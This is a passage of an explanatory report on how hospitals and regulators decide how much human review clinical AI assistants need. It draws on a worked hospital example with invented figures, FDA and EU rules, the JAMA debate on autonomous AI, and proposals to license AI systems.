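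*AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, a news agency story republished by The Western Journal, reports that Nolla's agreement requires two physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage. HealthDay mentions only one. If two must approve, Nolla faces the stricter of the two rules compared above.

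## Deciding how much supervision to require

Utah fixed the number of patients in each phase of its pilot in advance, but set no error rate that Doctronic had to meet. Such gaps are common. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks don't clearly define how human oversight should change as an AI becomes more autonomous. A hospital can fill much of this gap by writing down exactly what it wants to claim about the assistant and working out what evidence would support that claim.

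### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The AI helps these clinicians | The same clinicians' results with and without the AI on comparable cases, judged against an independent reference standard | A high agreement rate |
| It will help other clinicians | Results from many representative clinicians, with an interval for a new one | More cases from the same few clinicians |
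| Later review can replace prior review | The AI's own rate of serious errors, the catch rate when clinicians check afterwards, and the share of errors they can still put right by then | Good final results under prior review |
| The AI can act alone on named cases | The AI's uncorrected error rate on those cases, compared with the clinician alone and the two together, from enough cases to rule out an intolerable rate of serious harm | Exam scores, or an average over the whole caseload |

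Evidence for one claim usually doesn't carry over to another. The reader studies of chest X-rays and melanoma support the first claim, since clinicians did better with the AI, but the AI did even better alone. An assistant could also be safe to use alone but fail to improve clinicians' performance because they ignore it.

The last claim has a precedent in diabetic eye screening, where AI already examines patients without a clinician interpreting the images. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* describes this use as a pioneering case for technology, regulation, liability and payment. But it involves only one kind of examination, so it is weak evidence about an assistant that handles whatever problems patients bring to it.

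### Why good results under prior review aren't enough

Under prior review, an AI error reaches a patient only if the clinician misses it, so a clean record partly reflects the clinician's work. Suppose a hospital sees no serious harm in 1,000 cases. The true rate of serious harm could still be about 0.3%. If clinicians caught 90% of the AI's serious errors, only one in ten got through, so the AI could have been making them in up to 3% of cases. If clinicians caught only 50%, the AI's rate could have been at most 0.6%. A clean record therefore shows less about the AI when the supervisor is better. The hospital can learn more from the cases where clinicians overrode the AI, but independent experts have to judge those overrides first.

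Later review adds a problem of timing. If *r* is the share of caught errors that the clinician can still put right, then:

**final error rate under later review = *e*(1 − *cr*) + (1 − *e*)*v***

Suppose the AI makes serious errors in 2% of cases and clinicians catch 80% of them. If clinicians review the AI's output before it takes effect, 0.4% of cases end in a serious error, ignoring cases where they wrongly override the AI. If the same clinicians review the same AI's output afterwards and can correct only half of the errors they catch, the rate triples to 1.2%.

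*r* depends on the task. It might be close to 1 for a misleading message about cholesterol, and close to 0 for a drug to which the patient is severely allergic. A hospital can't learn *r* from prior review, because the errors that clinicians catch never take effect.

The catch rate may also fall. Reversing a decision that has already taken effect means phoning the patient and admitting a mistake, so clinicians may want a stronger reason before they object. If the catch rate in this example fell to 60%, the final rate would rise to 1.4%.

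### A decision procedure, applied to one hospital

Suppose a hospital receives 40,000 routine outpatient blood test results a year. It is considering an AI that reads each result with the patient's record, then proposes either a follow-up or a message saying that the patient needs no action. The numbers in this example are invented.

#### Name the task and the caseload

The hospital divides the results into 30,000 simple ones and 10,000 complex ones. A simple result comes from a patient with no long-term illness and has at most one slightly abnormal value. The hospital sorts results by facts in the record instead of the AI's confidence, so an overconfident AI can't move a difficult case into the simple group. The scheme excludes dangerously abnormal results because the laboratory reports those by phone.

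#### Set tolerable rates first

The hospital defines a serious error as telling a patient that they need no action when they need prompt treatment. A past audit suggests that clinicians make this error in about 20 of every 10,000 simple results. The hospital will drop prior review for a group only if it is 95% confident that the AI makes fewer than 15 such errors per 10,000 results in that group. Needless follow-ups matter less, so the hospital sets a separate limit of 5% for them.

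The figure of 15 is a value judgement. Another hospital might reasonably choose 5, but each hospital should choose its figure before seeing any results.

#### Measure the AI and the clinicians separately

The hospital runs a silent trial on 6,000 simple and 2,000 complex results. Experts then judge the AI's proposals and the clinicians' decisions without knowing which is which. At two minutes a result, this takes them about 270 hours. They find:

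- simple results: 3 serious errors by the AI and 12 by the clinicians
- complex results: 20 serious errors by the AI and 12 by the clinicians

The AI's error rate for simple results is 5 per 10,000, with an upper bound of about 13, so it passes. A fourth error would have raised the bound to just above 15. For complex results the error rate is 100 per 10,000, so it clearly fails.

The hospital then starts using the AI with prior review of every result, and tests its clinicians with planted errors on a separate platform. The clinicians catch 60% of the serious errors in simple results and 70% in complex ones. Experts also check every override from this period and find that clinicians wrongly cancelled an urgent follow-up in 5 of every 10,000 simple results and 10 of every 10,000 complex ones.

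#### Compare the three arrangements

| Serious errors per 10,000 results | Clinician alone | AI alone | AI with prior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple results | 20 | 5 | 7 |
| Complex results | 60 | 100 | 40 |

For simple results, clinicians remove 3 of the AI's 5 errors but add 5 of their own, leaving 7. That increase is too small to show that review does harm, but there is no evidence here that it helps. For complex results, clinicians remove 70 errors and add 10, so prior review is the best of the three options.

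An average over all 40,000 results would have hidden this. The average is about 15 serious errors per 10,000 results with prior review and 29 with the AI alone, which would seem to justify prior review for every result.

#### Count the clinicians' time

A clinician takes three minutes to decide on a result without the assistant and one minute to review the assistant's proposal. Reviewing every proposal before it is acted on would take 667 hours a year. Reviewing only the proposals for complex results beforehand, and a 10% sample of the simple ones afterward, would take 217 hours.

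The hospital could use some of the time saved to review complex results for longer. If a second minute of review raised the catch rate for these results from 70% to 85%, serious errors would fall from 40 to 25 per 10,000, and review would take another 167 hours. That seems a much better use of the time than reviewing simple results.

#### Widen in steps

The hospital first lets messages about simple results go out before review, and clinicians check every one within two days. This stage lasts for 6,000 results, or about ten weeks. If the AI passes again on these new cases, clinicians check only a random 10% of these messages. They still review messages about complex results before they go out.

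The new cases matter because the hospital may have adjusted the line between simple and complex results after seeing where the AI failed, which would make the AI look more reliable on simple results than it is. Chatrath and colleagues propose a framework for AI agents in which an organisation chooses the cheapest oversight rule that meets its target, freezes the rule, and then tests it on cases that weren't used to choose it. The rule passes only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate meets the target. If the organisation changes the rule after seeing those results, it needs another set of new cases.

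#### Fix in advance what restores supervision

The AI would make about 15 serious errors a year in simple results, compared with about 60 by clinicians working alone. Restoring prior review after any serious error would therefore suspend the scheme every few weeks. The hospital investigates every serious error, but restores prior review of simple results only if a quarter's sample contains at least two.

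This check could easily miss a rise in serious errors. The quarterly sample has 750 results, and even if the AI's rate of serious errors tripled, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the sample contained none. The hospital therefore also counts needless follow-ups, which the AI proposes in about 4% of simple results, or 30 per sample. Finding more than 45 in a quarterly sample also restores prior review. This second rule would almost certainly detect a doubling in the rate of needless follow-ups, but serious errors could increase without a rise in these minor ones.

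For complex results, the trigger for switching the AI off should be the clinicians' catch rate. Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the weakest reviewer performance at which a system still meets its target. Here, the hospital can calculate the catch rate below which prior review is worse for patients than clinicians working alone. With 100 AI errors and 10 wrongful overrides per 10,000 results, that rate is 50%, and the hospital should switch the AI off for complex results if clinicians fall below it.

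### When to measure again

| Change | What it can alter | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | AI error rate, sometimes only for certain cases | Returns to prior review, reruns stored cases and has experts judge those where the proposal changed |
| Clinicians leave or join | Catch rate and wrongful override rate | Tests new clinicians with planted errors |
| The workload rises | Mostly the catch rate | Repeats the planted-error test at the new pace |
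| A new clinic starts sending results | All three rates | Runs a silent trial on that clinic's cases |

Rerunning stored cases on an updated model takes little work. If the model gave a different answer in 160 of the 8,000 silent-trial results, experts could judge those in about five hours. The hospital has to know about an update to check it, so its contract should require notice and preferably let the hospital keep the old version until the check is complete.

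A new medical guideline can also make an unchanged AI wrong. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, wants the AI tools that insurers use to review care to be audited every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. The same rule would make sense for assistants in hospitals.

Staff turnover can increase serious errors as much as a bad update. If half of the clinicians who review complex results left and their replacements caught only 40% of the AI's errors, the overall rate of serious errors would rise from 40 to 55 per 10,000. That is still slightly better than the rate of 60 for clinicians working without the AI, but the rate for the new clinicians using it would be 70.

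A heavier workload may show up first in the time records. If complex results rose from 10,000 to 15,000 a year with no extra hours for review, the average time per review would fall from 60 seconds to 40. The hospital could act on that drop without waiting for errors to appear.

### What regulators ask for

#### Tests of the software and of its users

For software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, FDA treats the software's own accuracy and its effect on clinicians as separate questions. FDA's guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers standalone tests and clinical assessment under different headings. *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes both a standalone test and a reader study as requirements. But FDA's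 guidance is a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

An Innolitics summary of a dental X-ray device shows the value of testing software both alone and with readers. Readers using the software found 16.2 percentage points more of the lesions around tooth roots. But what appears to be their specificity fell from 83.2% to 76.1%, compared with 82.2% for the software alone. Readers using the software apparently raised more false alarms than either did alone, which neither test would have shown by itself.

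#### Software that FDA doesn't review

A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (final guidance, January 2026) explains which software qualifies. The software must not analyse medical images or similar signals. It must work from medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

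FDA has relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it will not enforce device requirements against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. But the National Law Review reports that FDA will consider time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation.

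This criterion concerns whether clinicians have the opportunity to check the software's output, but the trials in earlier sections show that clinicians with a good opportunity to check can still miss most errors. A hospital that buys excluded software may receive no performance evidence that FDA has reviewed, so it has more reason to measure what share of the software's errors its own clinicians catch.

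#### FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and is taking comments until 19 October. The agency stresses that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't set out what the FDA will expect from companies.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) places each function on a grid, according to how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It ranks autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software for patients may rank as riskier than the same software for clinicians, because patients can't check the output. The paper also counts needless escalation as a failure.

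Manufacturers would first test the finished product, rather than the underlying model, on standard benchmarks. They would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways, including silent trials, actors playing patients and prospective studies. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each region of the grid would need. The FDA does ask how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates from their model suppliers.

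FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade and has been urging FDA to accept it since 2024. The trade would also bring business to firms like Innolitics. Monitoring finds problems that no earlier study could have predicted, such as the effects of an update. But it is slow to detect rare serious errors, as the invented hospital's quarterly sample shows, so it can't fully replace a large test before sale.

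#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

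These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, a group that normally includes medical devices.

The EU AI Act mandates human oversight of high-risk AI, but FDA guidance is non-binding, so *From Agents to Governance* overstates the FDA's position when it describes both as mandates. Article 14 of the Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision in advance, so later review might satisfy it for some tasks. It also sets no minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch, but a hospital could hardly show that its oversight was effective without measuring that share.

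### The dispute over physician review

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians working with or without it in five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They write that keeping physicians involved to correct the AI is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

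Two of the four have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company. Vinod Khosla invests in Curai and OpenAI, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

#### The evidence for AI alone

Emanuel and his co-authors rely partly on Goh's trial and on the pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which adding people to an AI that outperformed them made results worse. They also cite direct comparisons between AI and physicians. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, and physicians did so in about 16% of a subset of those cases. In another, AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians.

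epocrates points out that nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations. It also notes that Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss a less favourable analysis of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Better models do make old comparisons a poor guide to what AI can do now. But Goh's trial used GPT-4, so the same objection applies to one of their main pieces of evidence about physicians and AI working together.

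A physician's review also doesn't necessarily worsen the results of an AI that is better than the physician. The break-even catch rates showed that even a fairly inattentive physician can improve on an AI that errs in 10% of cases. The pooled experiments suggest that review often does worsen the results of an AI that outperforms the physician, but the effect in a given clinic depends on *c* and *v*, which the clinic can measure.

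#### The case for physician authority

Under the AMA's 2026 policies, AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and physician oversight is essential whenever AI is used in patient care. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In reply to the *JAMA* piece, he questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The AMA has an interest in requiring oversight, since its members' income and status depend partly on keeping this authority.

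Physicians largely agree with the AMA. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey in which 99% wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions independently. These preferences can affect whether a supervision scheme works, but they aren't evidence about accuracy.

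*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) also supports this side. It summarises a Stanford–Harvard review that found the most consistent benefits where AI supported clinicians instead of replacing them. Ethan Goh, whose trial the *JAMA* piece relies on, helped lead the review. However, Handler's examples mostly compare clinicians with and without AI, so they can't show that clinicians using AI outperform AI alone. The review's stronger point is that only 5% of more than 500 medical AI studies used real patient data. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, likewise argues for caution, based on medicine's long experience of trying to improve the quality of care.

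#### Evidence and accountability

Studies could settle some of these disagreements: whether review lowers accuracy for a particular task, whether results from written cases hold for real patients, and whether clinicians lose skill. Others are partly factual too, though they look like matters of principle. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson, a consultant at the health care company Optum, recalls intensive care patients whose scans and scores showed no change. She acted on a feeling that something was wrong, and believes that doing so changed the outcome. Researchers could test such instincts by recording them as they occur, including those that prove mistaken.

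Accuracy figures cannot settle who should answer for a mistake. Ackerson argues that someone has to answer for the outcome when an algorithm gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A hospital could accept this and still let an AI act alone on simple blood tests if the law made the hospital or the developer answerable. The article *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* proposes linking legal liability to how far a system operates from meaningful human review.

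If a physician signs hundreds of AI decisions a day without time to check them, patients can hold the physician responsible for errors but have very little protection from them. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that liability, regulation and payment are still based on having a supervising human, so even a hospital persuaded by their evidence might not be able to act on it yet.

### Licensing AI systems as clinicians

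*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes answering both questions by licensing AI systems much as states license clinicians. An AI would first pass tests of defined skills, then work under supervision in accredited health systems. Its licence would specify its functions, its patients and its degree of autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, and could withdraw permission.

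According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the AI would retake updated tests every year. Supervising clinicians and hospitals would be liable for higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable for lower-risk functions that the AI performs with more autonomy.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then handle a set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases, before receiving a one- or two-year licence. They also propose a new federal office to run the system. Wachter and Emanuel evidently agree on licensing but disagree about supervision. Wachter has argued that physicians aided by AI will provide the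 best care, and Emanuel set out to rebut that view in his August piece.

Licensing is useful because it limits permission to a named scope and a fixed period. The exam is probably the least useful part, since models can score very well on factual questions and much worse on cases. The supervised period could show how well the AI handles cases, but only if assessors record its proposals before clinicians correct them. Otherwise the AI would pass partly because of its supervisors' corrections. The licence would also have to apply to one version of the software, because an updated model may behave quite differently from the one that passed.

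Licensing rules can also make supervision hard to restore. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would create licence classes with four levels of autonomy. Its licensing board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. If error rates rose across a class of products, a minority of the board could therefore block a rule requiring closer supervision.
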